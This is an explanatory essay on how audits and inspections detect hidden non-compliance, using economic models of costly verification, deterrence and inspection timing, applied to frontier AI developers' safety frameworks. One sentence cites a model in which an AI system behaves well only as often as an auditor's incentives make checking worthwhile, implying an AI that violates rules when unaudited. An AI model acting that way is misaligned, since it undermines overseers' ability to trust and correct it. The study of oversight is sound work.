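# How Audits and Inspections Detect Hidden Non-Compliance, and What This Means for AI Developers

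## What audits, inspections and certification are for

Audits, inspections and certification are ways to check whether an organisation follows the rules that apply to it when outsiders cannot tell by watching. Governments inspect restaurants and nuclear plants, companies audit their suppliers, and investors rely on auditors when they read a company's accounts. The public cannot see many violations, such as when a laboratory invents a test result, a crew skips a safety step, or a state runs an undeclared plant.

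Suppose the law requires a factory to run its pollution filter whenever the factory operates. The filter costs money for every hour it runs, and a manager can switch it off from the control room. The factory looks the same from the street whether the filter is on or off.

### Hidden action and the cost of looking

Economists call the manager's choice a hidden action. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) describes the general case, in which an agent chooses what to do and a principal's welfare depends on the choice. Pollution control is one of Arrow's own examples, with society as the principal and the polluter as the agent. The principal cannot observe the action directly, and cannot reliably infer it from the outcome because other things affect the outcome too. If the sulfur dioxide in a town's air came only from one chimney, a monitor on the town hall roof would reveal what the manager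 did. But the wind and the neighbouring factories also affect the reading, so a high reading proves little about any one plant.

Data from China suggest that the example is realistic. In *Disguised Pollution*, Agarwal, Han and colleagues (2024) found that sulfur dioxide readings in areas dense with factories rise by 10.8% four hours after sunset, when smoke is harder to see. They concluded that physical inspections by the environment ministry may reduce polluting after dark only temporarily. The readings point to a pattern across many factories but do not identify the ones responsible, which is the difficulty Arrow described.

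Arrow distinguished hidden action from hidden information, where the agent has learned something that the principal has not. The factory's engineers may know that the filter is wearing out, while everyone else can see that the plant is running but cannot judge whether it should be. The textbook definition in CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* also counts an action as hidden if the principal can observe it but a court cannot verify it. A neighbour who sees dark smoke at midnight may know what happened but be unable to prove it in court.

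The obvious remedy is to inspect, but inspections cost money. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) gave the first formal treatment of when they are worth paying for. In the model, one party, say a firm, receives a random return that nobody else can see. An investor can learn the true return only if the firm bears a verification cost, which Townsend suggested interpreting as the cost of an audit. Before the return is known, the two sides agree on when an audit will happen and how much the firm will pay in each case.

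If the firm could pay the investor less by reporting a bad year, it would report one every time, so the payment without an audit must be a fixed sum that does not depend on the firm's report. The firm must also have a reason to accept an audit when the agreement calls for one, so the payment after an audit plus the cost of the audit must be less than the fixed sum. Suppose the fixed sum is 100 and an audit costs 5. A firm that earned 150 or 300 pays 100 without an audit. A firm that earned 40 cannot pay 100, so it declares bankruptcy and submits to an audit, and the investor receives at most 35 after the cost of the audit. Townsend showed that under the best contract of this kind, audits happen only when returns fall below some threshold. Ordinary debt works roughly this way, as does insurance with a deductible, where insurers don't investigate small losses because policyholders don't file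 claims for them.

This idea is now usually called "costly state verification," but the model only partly fits the factory. The firm in the model hides how lucky it has been, while the factory's manager hides a decision. Audits in the model always reveal the truth, but real inspectors miss things. An unlucky firm in the model also asks to be audited, because the audit excuses it from paying in full, whereas no manager with the filter off will invite an inspector in. Townsend also found that checking at random can leave both sides better off than checking by a fixed rule, and acknowledged that this was a major criticism of the simpler scheme. The basic trade-off still applies to the factory, because constant checking is too expensive and somebody has to decide when to check and what to rely on in between.

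### Kinds of check

People use terms like "audit" and "inspection" loosely. The formal vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from two international standards organisations. The table defines the main terms in plain language.

| Term | Meaning | At the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A visit or direct look at a site, product or process to see whether it follows the rules | An official measures the gas leaving the chimney |
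| Audit | A structured check of records, systems and practices against stated claims or rules, ending in a written conclusion | An auditor compares a year of the filter's electricity use with the production logs |
| Conformity assessment | Any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets a specified standard | All the checks in this table, and laboratory tests of the filter |
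| Certification | A formal statement by an independent body that something meets the standard | A certificate for the factory's environmental management system |
| Accreditation | A formal statement by an independent body that a checker is competent | Approval of the firm that issued the certificate |

The auditee is the organisation being examined, whatever the type of check. In the European Union, some products legally need a conformity assessment before they go on sale. A notified body is a private organisation that an EU country has authorised to do these assessments.

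Inspections and audits gather evidence, while certification is a statement to outsiders that rests on such evidence. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, make this the main division in the field. They add that an inspection generally demonstrates conformity only for the items examined, or for the batch they came from. For example, a clean chimney reading at noon on Tuesday is no evidence about Tuesday night. An audit can cover a whole past year if the records are honest. A certificate covers a future period, so many certification schemes include surveillance, meaning repeated checks after the certificate is issued. In the United States, for example, the private bodies that certify radio transmitters must later obtain samples from the supplier or the market, check them again and report to the regulator every year.

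It also matters who does the checking. ISO/IEC call a check first-party when the organisation examines itself, second-party when the examiner has a user's interest in the result, as a customer does, and third-party when the examiner is independent of the organisation and has no such interest. An outside consultant who works under the organisation's control therefore still carries out a first-party check. ISO/IEC also list regulators who protect consumers and the public among the second parties, although in everyday speech most people would call a government inspector independent.

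Only a third party can certify. A manufacturer may test and inspect its own goods, as the Standards Portal sets out, but it can then issue only a supplier's declaration of conformity. According to Carnahan and Phelps, such declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, penalties are adequate, or someone can remove bad products from the market. Independence in the ISO/IEC sense means that the auditee does not control the auditor, though it may still pay the auditor.

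### Three jobs of a check

A check can find existing violations so that someone can stop them and repair the damage. It can also deter future violations, because a manager who thinks an inspector might come tonight may leave the filter on. Finally, it can help outsiders, such as neighbours, a bank or a buyer with a reputation to protect, judge whether the factory complies with the rules.

These jobs compete for the same inspectors. Suppose an agency has a hundred factories to watch and a budget for ten visits a year. To find as many violations as possible, it should inspect the ten factories with the worst records. But if the other ninety learn that it does this every year, inspections give them no reason to run their filters. To deter violations, the agency has to give every factory some chance of a visit. If the public wants to know how many of the hundred comply, the agency should choose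 the ten at random and accept that most visits will turn up nothing.

Success also looks different in each case. If the purpose is to find violations, an inspection that finds none has achieved nothing. If the purpose is deterrence, finding none may be the best outcome, since deterrence comes from the expectation of a visit and the penalty that would follow. For outsiders, the value of a finding of no violations depends on how hard the inspector looked and whether the conclusion reaches them in a form they can use.

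Advance warning can help an audit do one job and hinder another. The auditee knows the date of an announced check in advance, gets hours or days of warning before a short-notice check, and cannot predict the date of an unannounced check. Before an announced visit, the factory's manager can put the maintenance records in order and arrange for the right engineer to be on site, which helps an auditor who wants to understand the filter. The manager can also switch the filter on just for the visit, which hides the non-compliance from an auditor who is trying to detect it.

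Regulators rarely rely on a single check. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, requires independent testing of children's products. It also uses fines, criminal penalties, market surveillance and recalls (Carnahan and Phelps).

### Why the number of violations found is ambiguous

The number of violations an inspection programme finds is a poor measure of how well it works, because the number rises both when compliance gets worse and when inspectors get better. On average, it equals the number of violations present multiplied by the detection rate, which is the chance that an inspection finds a violation that is there. Suppose a factory commits ten violations and inspectors catch 30% of them, which gives a count of three. The agency then buys better instruments, the detection rate doubles to 60%, and the factory responds by cutting its violations to six. The expected count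 rises to 3.6, even though the factory now commits 40% fewer violations.

Jin and Lee (2014), in *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance*, separated the two effects in Florida's restaurant inspections. Until late 2003, the state's inspectors marked violations on a two-page paper form with 55 broad categories. The state then began issuing handheld computers that reminded them of about 1,000 specific violations. Restaurants did not expect the device the first time an inspector brought one, so their kitchens should have been as clean as at the last paper inspection. Any increase in recorded violations at that visit therefore reflects better detection. Jin and Lee estimated the increase at 11.3%. After that, restaurants knew what to expect, and each further use of the device lowered the number of recorded violations by 5.4%.

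The 5.4% is an upper limit on how much the restaurants improved, because inspectors who expect a cleaner kitchen may also search it less thoroughly. The method also depends on the devices not having gone first to restaurants with bad records, and Jin and Lee found no sign that they had. Their best evidence of real improvement comes from outside the inspection reports. Use of the devices was associated with fewer outbreaks of food poisoning from restaurants. Average violation counts were higher with the device, so anyone who compared only those averages would have concluded that it had done little for hygiene.

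Violation counts also depend on the inspector's schedule, not just on how clean the kitchen is. Toffel (2017) and a co-author analysed thousands of food safety inspections and found that inspectors cite fewer violations with each successive visit of the day, and fewer when a visit might keep them at work late.

An agency also has a perverse incentive if its budget or reputation depends on the count. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises governments on economic policy, warns in its toolkit for inspectorates that those judged by violations detected do better when compliance stays low. It recommends judging them by improvements in compliance and by outcomes such as safety and health. This is sound advice, but a raw count of violations does not measure compliance. Researchers get around this by checking a random sample, by using an unexpected change in detection, as Jin and Lee did,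 or by finding an independent measure of the harm.

A count of zero violations is no easier to interpret. An audit is clean if it reports no violation, even if there was one. Suppose a fifth of all factories switch off their filters and an audit catches half of them. Out of 100 audited factories, 80 comply and pass, 10 cheat and fail, and 10 cheat and pass. One clean audit in nine then comes from a factory that cheats. With a detection rate of 90%, the share falls to about one in 41. A reader who does not know the detection rate cannot tell which of these shares applies.

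### Why AI developers fit the problem

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, and counts companies that substantially extend an existing model as developers. Many frontier developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their own models. A framework might commit the company to test whether a new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and to withhold it if the results are bad enough.

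Outsiders can use the finished product and read what the company publishes about it. They cannot see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the records of its training, how staff use it inside the company, or the meeting where someone decided the test results were good enough. Brundage and colleagues argue that published reports rarely contain enough detail to establish the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. A company may also never release some of its models, and testing its public products reveals nothing about those.

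Both of Arrow's problems are present here. Outsiders cannot see whether the company ran the tests it promised, which is a hidden action, or what its researchers learned from them, which is hidden information. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do, because some of the details would help people misuse or steal the models if everything were published. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain from such a regime, though the paper's description of what outsiders cannot see does not depend on that.

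They argue that audits can do all three jobs. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. A company that expects an independent review may invest in precautions earlier. Audits could also let investors, insurers and customers tell careful developers from careless ones, who can now make the same claims while spending less. Only the first job comes with examples from AI. The other two are predictions based largely on other industries, and audit laws and voluntary commitments began to test them only in 2026.

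A legislature wrote the rule about the factory's filter, while an AI developer writes its own safety framework. An audit can establish whether the developer followed the framework, but the framework itself may be too weak. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot that can meet a standard for the electrical safety of its cord and still have a dangerous heating element, if the standard does not cover the element.

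## How the chance of being caught deters violations

The manager who switches off the factory's filter saves money tonight but risks a penalty later. Whether this saves money overall depends on how likely an inspector is to come, how likely the inspector is to notice, and how much the factory would lose if caught. Economists have analyzed this decision, as well as a harder version in which the inspector also acts strategically.

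### The auditee's calculation

Let p be the inspection probability, the chance that a given auditee is inspected in a given period, and let d be the detection rate. The auditee gains g by violating and loses F, the penalty, if an inspector catches it. On average, then, violating brings in g − pdF, while complying brings in nothing extra. The auditee complies when

p × d × F ≥ g

Suppose that leaving the filter off for a year saves the factory 10, that inspectors visit one factory in five each year, and that a visit catches half of the violations. The chance of getting caught is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, so the penalty must be at least 100 to deter this. The penalty includes everything the factory loses when caught, so if the regulator also takes back the 10 that the factory saved, a fine of 90 is enough.

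The condition is a simple case of Becker's (1974) general argument about offences in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. If offenders are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty, so an agency could halve its inspections, double the penalty and deter just as well. Becker showed that the cheapest way to deter such offenders is to catch almost none of them and impose enormous penalties on those caught, because inspections use up money while a fine only moves it from one party to another.

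Becker doubted that real offenders fit the assumptions behind combining a low chance of capture with a harsh penalty, though people often cite this policy as his recommendation. People with experience in the courts thought that certainty of punishment deterred more than severity, and early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States mostly supported this view. In Becker's framework, this pattern means that offenders enjoy risk, and the best policy against them combines a real chance of capture with a limited penalty. Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh, so raising the penalty can make conviction less likely. The studies covered crimes like burglary and car theft, so they are weak evidence about how companies treat risk.

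### When the inspector is calculating too

So far p has been fixed, but the inspector chooses it. If every factory complied, the inspector could save money by not inspecting. The factories would then switch off their filters, and the inspector would have a reason to inspect again. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose a visit costs the inspector c, and an undetected violation does harm L. An inspector that detects a violation stops it in time to prevent the harm. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The table shows the average result for each side when c = 1 and L = 50, with the other numbers as before.

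| | Factory complies | Factory violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Factory 0, inspector −1 | Factory −40, inspector −26 |
| Inspector stays away | Factory 0, inspector 0 | Factory +10, inspector −50 |

A violating factory that receives a visit gains 10 and has a 50% chance of losing 100, for an average payoff of −40. The inspector pays 1 for the visit and has a 50% chance of suffering the harm of 50, for an average payoff of −26.

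In every cell of the table, one side would do better by switching. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, both sides randomise, each with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options. The factory is indifferent when pdF = g, so the inspector visits with probability g/(dF), which is 20%. A visit costs the inspector c and prevents harm of dL if the factory is violating, so the inspector is indifferent when the factory violates with probability c/(dL), which is 4%.

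The penalty does not appear in the formula for the violation rate. If the legislature doubles the penalty to 200, the inspector cuts its visits from 20% to 10%, and factories still violate 4% of the time. The inspector's average total loss also stays at 2, because its spending on visits falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while undetected harm rises from 1.8 to 1.9.

Better inspections reduce violations. Halving the cost of a visit cuts the violation rate from 4% to 2%. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 100% has the same effect and halves the number of visits needed. The handheld computers that Jin and Lee studied in Florida's restaurants are a real example of this kind of improvement.

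Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, applied this reasoning to criminals and the police. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reaches the same result for an AI system that solves tasks and an auditor that checks its work. In this model, a larger penalty for the system leads to fewer audits, and how often the system behaves well depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards.

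### Do larger penalties really change nothing?

The result holds only within limits. In the example, a penalty below 20 would not deter anyone even if the inspector came every time, because half the penalty would be less than the gain of 10. Raising the penalty from 15 to 25 therefore cuts the violation rate from 100% to 4%, but raising it further has no effect on the rate.

The effect of a fine also depends on who keeps it. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) analyses a game in which the inspector does. A larger fine then makes each visit more profitable, so the inspector is willing to visit even when violations are rare, and the equilibrium violation rate falls. Few people would want a safety inspector to have that incentive, but an agency whose reputation grows with the size of its fines may have a weaker form of it.

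Economists argued for years about Tsebelis's result that penalties change only the behaviour of the police. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) reviews the dispute. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen objected that police can commit to an announced policy, and that offenders usually choose how much to offend, not just whether to. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) replied with two further models that gave the same result. Franckx then models a firm that can choose among several levels of spending on compliance. Small changes in the fines don't affect the firm's behaviour, but large ones can change which levels it chooses between. A regulator could therefore use fines to move a firm from gross violations to minor ones, even if the firm breaks the rules just as often. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using mainly British evidence and concludes that harsher penalties may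 reduce offending, though less reliably than rewarding people who obey the law.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction in a laboratory experiment with 196 people. Some participants could steal 5 points from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. The penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. In equilibrium, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%.

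Theft and inspection both fell when the penalty rose. In the experiment that began with the low penalty, theft rates in a typical round dropped from between 54% and 66% to between 33% and 46%. Inspection rates dropped from around 50% to between 31% and 40%, a much smaller change than predicted. Rauhut and Junker argue that penalties deter because people are imperfect strategists. They say inspectors don't cut back as far as they could when penalties rise, so violating becomes less attractive. A simulation in which about half of each decision was random matched the data well. The players had only small sums at stake, and a regulator facing the same few companies for years might learn to play closer to the equilibrium. Still, the theory alone doesn't show that a larger fine is useless.

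### What commitment buys

Suppose the inspector can commit to visiting a randomly chosen 21% of factories, whatever it expects to find. A violation then brings a factory a gain of 10 but an expected penalty of 10.5, so every factory complies. The inspector's only loss is the 0.21 per factory it spends on visits, compared with an average loss of 2 without commitment. Visits are barely more frequent than before, but the inspector does much better because the factories know it won't stop visiting once they comply.

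Larger penalties are useful again, but only if the inspector sticks to the visiting rate it announces. If the penalty is 200, a rate just above 10% is enough for full compliance, at a cost to the inspector of about 0.1. This is Becker's trade-off between the probability and severity of punishment.

In *Inspection games*, a survey of the field, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this arrangement leadership and argue that it suits inspectors because they can announce their strategy publicly, while an auditee can hardly announce that it plans to break the law. An inspector can commit to a rate of inspection without revealing the dates of its visits.

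The promise is hard to keep. When it works, every visit finds a compliant factory, so the inspector could save money by skipping the next visit. If the factories suspect the inspector will do this, the promise is no longer credible and both sides are back in the original game. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, suggests using a roulette wheel, or another device whose odds both sides can verify, to decide whether to inspect. A law that fixes a minimum number of visits could serve the same purpose. An agency will struggle to commit if it is judged by the violations it finds, a practice the OECD warns against.

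### When the auditee can count the visits

An inspector often has a fixed number of visits to use in a year. After the last visit, the auditee can break the rules without risking another inspection until the next year begins. Dresher first analysed this problem in the 1960s, when researchers were working out how to verify arms control treaties.

Suppose an inspector makes one visit over two months, and a visit always catches a violation in progress. The auditee gains 1 if it violates successfully and loses 1 if it is caught. If the inspector visits in the first month, the auditee can violate freely in the second. If the inspector waits, the auditee knows the visit must come in the second month and complies then. In equilibrium, the inspector visits in the first month with probability 1/3. An auditee that violates in the first month therefore succeeds with probability 2/3 and is caught with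 probability 1/3, for an average gain of 1/3. An auditee that violates only after the visit has taken place also gains 1/3 on average, so it has no reason to prefer either plan.

The same method works for longer periods. With one visit in twelve months and the same payoffs, the inspector should choose each of the first eleven months with probability 1/13 and the last with probability 2/13.

In Dresher's model, the inspector looks for a single violation, or for as many as the auditee can fit in. Von Stengel allowed any number of violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb. The inspector does not learn what happened in the months without a visit. Von Stengel proved that the best schedule depends only on how many months and visits remain, not on how much material is already missing, so the inspector can follow it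 without knowing what it has missed. The proof requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to its reward. A flat fine would not meet this condition, because it would be large compared with the reward for the first theft and small compared with the reward for the last.

Commitment helps here too. Von Stengel extended a result by Maschler to show that if the inspector commits to the same odds, the auditee complies for as long as any visits remain. Once they run out, it violates at every opportunity it wants to use. In the two-month example, the auditee violates one time in three. Von Stengel mentions an alternative, which is to agree on an overall frequency and use a public random draw. If the inspector draws lots every month with a 20% chance of a visit, a visit in January does not make February any safer for the auditee. The inspector would need a flexible budget, because the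 number of visits would vary from year to year.

### What a clean audit proves

Outsiders face a different question from the auditee's. They have seen an audit report with no violations in it and want to know how much to trust it. In the earlier example, where a fifth of all factories violate and an audit catches half of them, one clean audit lowers the probability of a violation from 20% to about 11%. If a second, independent audit is also clean, the calculation is

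(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.85 ≈ 6%

A third clean audit lowers the figure to 3%, and it takes five to get below 1%. Three of these audits still lower it less than one clean audit with a 90% detection rate, which lowers it to the one in 41 (about 2.4%) given earlier.

The detection rate depends partly on how much of the auditee's work the auditor looks at. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a personal data audit in which the auditor checks 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and recognises a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given faulty control is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. The text concludes that the detection rate matters more than how often the audits happen. Its numbers don't quite support this, because perfect detection would raise the chance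 in a single audit only to 40%, while a second audit in the same year would raise it to 54%. The conclusion depends on cost, and the text does argue that automated checks can improve detection for almost nothing.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record in a large set, an auditor needs a random sample of about three divided by the fault rate. If 1% of the records are faulty, the chance that 299 randomly chosen records are all sound is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%, so a sample of 299 is enough. If one record in a thousand is faulty, the auditor needs a sample of about 3,000.

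The rule assumes that the auditor, not the auditee, picks the records at random, and that the auditor recognises every fault in them. If the auditor overlooks half of the faulty records, the sample has to be about twice as large. Sampling is also much better at finding widespread carelessness than a single deliberate falsification. If a company has falsified one test report among 100,000 records, a random sample of 299 has a 0.3% chance of including it, so the auditor is unlikely to find it without a reason to look at that report in particular.

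### No audit is not a clean audit

A public register that lists only violations does not distinguish between a factory that has passed five audits and one that no inspector has ever visited. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) explains why the difference matters. A clean audit makes it more likely both that the firm complies and that the inspector is able to carry out audits. A year without an audit is no evidence about the firm's conduct, so it should not change an outsider's estimate of whether the firm complies. But it suggests that the inspector may be unable to carry out audits, and the firm may conclude that it is less likely to be caught.

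In Lukyanov's model, some inspectors are constrained and rarely complete an audit, while others can raise the chance of one by making an effort. The firm does not know which kind it faces. Suppose it thinks that both kinds are equally likely, that a constrained inspector has a 5% chance of completing an audit in a given year, and that a capable one making its best effort has a 40% chance. The firm then expects an audit with probability 22.5%, just above the 20% needed to deter it in the running example. That estimate should fall to about 18.5% after one year without an audit and about 8% after five. A firm that looked only at the coming year would start violating after the first year without an audit.

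Neither inspector has become less capable or less diligent over those years. In what Lukyanov calls a capacity trap, firms violate even though every capable inspector is trying as hard as it can. More effort may not restore deterrence, because the firm sees only whether an audit takes place. A clean audit can end a run of missed audits by showing that the inspector functions. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run leads to the trap under certain conditions, but not that such runs are common. If firms care a lot about the future, the run may have to be very long to guarantee the trap. Even so, the argument is a good reason for an agency to publish every audit it completes, including the clean ones.

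### Where the models fail

The basic condition assumes that the penalty can be as large as deterrence requires. In practice, a law may cap it, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the factory's owner has assets of 60, the inspector has to visit a third of the time to deter a gain of 10. If the gain rises to 35, even a guaranteed visit won't deter the owner, because the expected penalty is half of 60, or 30. The inspector then needs a higher detection rate per visit or a way to prevent the violation.

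The models also assume that auditees know their chance of getting caught, but deterrence depends on what auditees believe that chance to be. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take money meant for the German Red Cross. This person knew the penalty but not the chance of detection, which another member had chosen from five levels. When a participant had set the penalty deliberately, higher penalties went together with a higher chance of detection. But the potential takers' average estimate of that chance hardly changed with the penalty, and only about a third of them guessed the right level. Higher penalties still reduced taking, but the additional detection did little to deter people who didn't know about it. Participants played only once, so they could not learn the chance of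 detection from experience, as a company inspected every year would.

Inspectors can also raise false alarms, accusing auditees who have complied. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) studied such inspections in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, where the inspector announces its procedures in advance. False alarms weaken deterrence because complying no longer guarantees avoiding the penalty. If a visit to a compliant factory wrongly leads to the penalty 10% of the time, violating raises the chance of a penalty per visit only from 10% to 50%, and the inspector in the example has to visit 25% of factories instead of 20% to deter violations.

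The figure of 6% after two clean audits is right only if the audits are independent, meaning that the second has a fresh chance of catching what the first missed. Suppose instead that this type of audit always catches half of the violating factories and never catches the other half, because they hide the violation too well. The detection rate is still 50%, and the first clean audit still lowers the probability of a violation from 20% to 11%. But every later audit of the same type will miss what the first one missed, so the probability stays at 11% however many clean audits follow. Lowering it further requires a different kind of check, such as measuring the gas in the chimney instead of rereading the factory's logs.

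## When a check should be announced and when it should be a surprise

As noted earlier, a manager who knows the date of an inspection can switch the filter on just for the visit. Economists call this kind of temporary clean-up window dressing. The usual argument for surprise inspections is that when compliance is costly, firms may comply only when they believe an inspection is likely (Makofske, 2018, *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*).

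Keeping an inspection date secret does not always make it unpredictable. Inspections of American nursing homes are unannounced but follow a fairly regular schedule. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that the homes reduce their efforts after one inspection and increase them as the next approaches.

Surprise matters less when compliance is slow to build or undo. A manager can switch on a filter in seconds but cannot train a maintenance crew overnight, and a trained crew still knows its job after the inspection. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) suggests that this is why teachers use both surprise quizzes and scheduled exams. Quizzes suit material that students could cram at short notice without learning much, while exams suit material that takes sustained study.

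### Information or effort

Varas and colleagues built a model to find when each kind of timing is best. In the model, a firm's quality is either high or low. Occasional shocks reset it, and the firm's effort makes a reset to high quality more likely but never certain. Outsiders cannot see this effort. The firm's income depends on its reputation, which is the public's estimate of the chance that its quality is high. An inspection reveals the current quality to everyone, and there are no fines. The inspector wants the firm to make full effort at all times and commits in advance to a rule for choosing inspection dates.

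Effort today pays off only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection. Let T be the time until that inspection, λ the rate at which shocks arrive, and r the rate at which the firm discounts future income. The firm makes full effort if, at every moment,

average of e^(−(r + λ)T) ≥ q

where q is the cost of effort as a share of what the effort would be worth if everyone could always see the firm's quality. The left side is close to 1 when an inspection is imminent and close to 0 when it is far away.

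Suppose that q is one half and r + λ is 1 per year. With fixed dates, the condition is hardest to meet just after an inspection, and it holds only if inspections are at most 0.69 years, or a little over eight months, apart. With random inspections at a constant hazard rate, the chance of a visit in the next week is the same however long ago the last one was, and the condition holds if visits come once a year on average. Fixed dates therefore require about 44% more inspections.

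Fixed dates require more inspections because they give the firm barely enough reason to make an effort just after a visit and far more than enough just before the next one. With a constant hazard rate, an inspection is equally likely at any moment, so the firm always has barely enough reason. The saving is greater when effort costs the firm little. If q is 0.1, fixed dates require almost four times as many inspections.

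An inspector may also want to know the firm's quality for its own sake. For example, a school inspectorate may want to know how good a school is because parents use its reports to choose schools. It would learn little by returning a week after a visit, because the school has probably not changed. Its uncertainty grows over time until the information is worth the cost of another visit. If the inspector only wants information, it should visit at that point, so fixed dates are best, because random visits would sometimes come too early and sometimes too late.

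Engineers who inspect ageing structures don't need surprise visits, because corrosion does not speed up when no visit is due. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that, for a single component, inspecting at regular intervals or whenever the estimated chance of failure passes a threshold costs about the same as following the best schedule that more elaborate methods can find.

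Most regulators want both information about firms and effort from them. Varas and colleagues proved that the best policy may then combine fixed and random timing. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday", a fixed period without inspections. When it ends, the inspector visits some firms immediately and the rest at random, at a constant hazard rate. In the example, a three-month holiday would mean visiting 28% of firms as soon as it ended and the others after a further wait averaging one year.

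Random dates are better when inspections or effort are expensive. When inspections are cheap, an inspector looking for information visits often enough to motivate firms even if the dates are fixed. Varas and colleagues expect that modest fines would also favour fixed dates, because firms would then depend less on the schedule for motivation.

### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

Fixed inspection dates can be best even when the inspector has no use for the information. Ball and Knoepfle, in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, study a principal who hires an agent for a long project. The agent would shirk if nobody checked. Working makes a breakthrough more likely and a breakdown less likely, and either event ends the project. In the basic version, an inspection reveals whether the agent has ever shirked, and if so, the principal ends the project.

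Inspecting at equal intervals is the cheapest way to keep an agent working if the work mainly produces breakthroughs, as at a start-up. When the work mainly prevents breakdowns, as at a nuclear plant, it is cheapest to inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection at any moment, however long ago the last one was.

This is because shirking changes the agent's attitude to risk over the timing of the punishment. An inspection next year threatens a shirker only if the project is still running then. At the plant, shirking may well have caused a breakdown by that time, so the shirker has much to fear from an inspection next week but little from a distant one. A gamble between an early and a late date therefore worries the shirker more than a date in between.

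Suppose the principal and the shirker would each lose 1 from an immediate inspection. Both losses shrink as the date moves further away, because both parties discount the future and the project may end first. At the plant, the shirker's loss shrinks faster, so let it be the square of the principal's. If the principal fixes a date at which its own expected loss is 0.5, the shirker's is 0.25. The principal could instead toss a coin to choose between an early date, with a loss of 0.9, and a late date, with a loss of 0.1. Its expected loss is still 0.5, but the shirker's rises to (0.81 + 0.01) / 2, or 0.41.

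At the start-up, shirking delays the breakthrough, so the project lasts longer. The shirker's figure now shrinks more slowly than the principal's, and is taken here to be the square root of the principal's. A shirker faces an expected loss of 0.71 with the fixed date and only 0.63 with the coin toss, so the fixed date deters shirking better.

Choosing between two inspection dates by coin toss would fail at the plant, because once the early date had passed, the agent would know that no inspection was near and could safely shirk. A constant hazard rate avoids this because an inspection is equally likely at every moment.

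Real inspections also miss some shirking. If shirking leaves evidence only some of the time, an agent who passes an inspection today would probably pass another one next week, so the principal should space inspections out. Ball and Knoepfle show that with such inspections, fixed dates are best even for some maintenance work. When effort has a large enough effect on breakdowns, the best schedule starts with a period without inspections and then becomes random. This resembles the holiday policy of Varas and colleagues, but here the inspection-free period is best because inspections can miss shirking, not because of the value of information.

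Ball and Knoepfle's argument for fixed inspection dates assumes that evidence of shirking lasts. They also consider an agent who can erase the evidence by going back to work. If the evidence disappears quickly, the agent can shirk for months and work hard just before a known date, so random inspections are again best. Random inspection suits the factory's filter both because the filter's job is to prevent harm and because a manager can switch it back on without leaving any trace in the chimney that it was off.

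### When the inspector cannot commit

Both models assume that the inspector sticks to its rule for choosing dates. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the auditee knows whether it complies and reports this to the inspector, who can check the report only by paying for an inspection. The auditee's effort makes compliance more likely but cannot guarantee it. The inspector can impose fines, but only up to the point where the auditee would rather close down.

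Achim and Knoepfle look for the cheapest arrangement in which the auditee always makes full effort and reports honestly. While the auditee reports that it complies, it pays nothing and the inspector visits at fixed intervals. When it reports a violation, it pays a fine immediately and keeps paying until it fixes the violation, but the inspector stays away. The first fine grows with the time since the last visit, because otherwise the auditee might keep quiet and hope to fix the problem before the inspector arrived.

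The intervals are fixed because the inspector cannot commit to inspecting, not because the auditee self-reports. As in the simpler inspection game, an inspector that expects to find compliance is tempted to skip the visit. If the auditee knows the date, it notices the missed visit and stops complying, which leaves the inspector worse off than if it had visited. Random visits are hard to sustain because the auditee cannot tell a skipped visit from one that was never due, so the inspector can skip visits unnoticed. Achim and Knoepfle prove that an inspector that cannot commit gains nothing from random visits.

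An inspector who can commit to an inspection policy in advance does better with random visits, even when the auditee reports its own violations. Self-reporting may strengthen the case for random visits, because an inspector who receives honest reports does not need visits to learn about violations.

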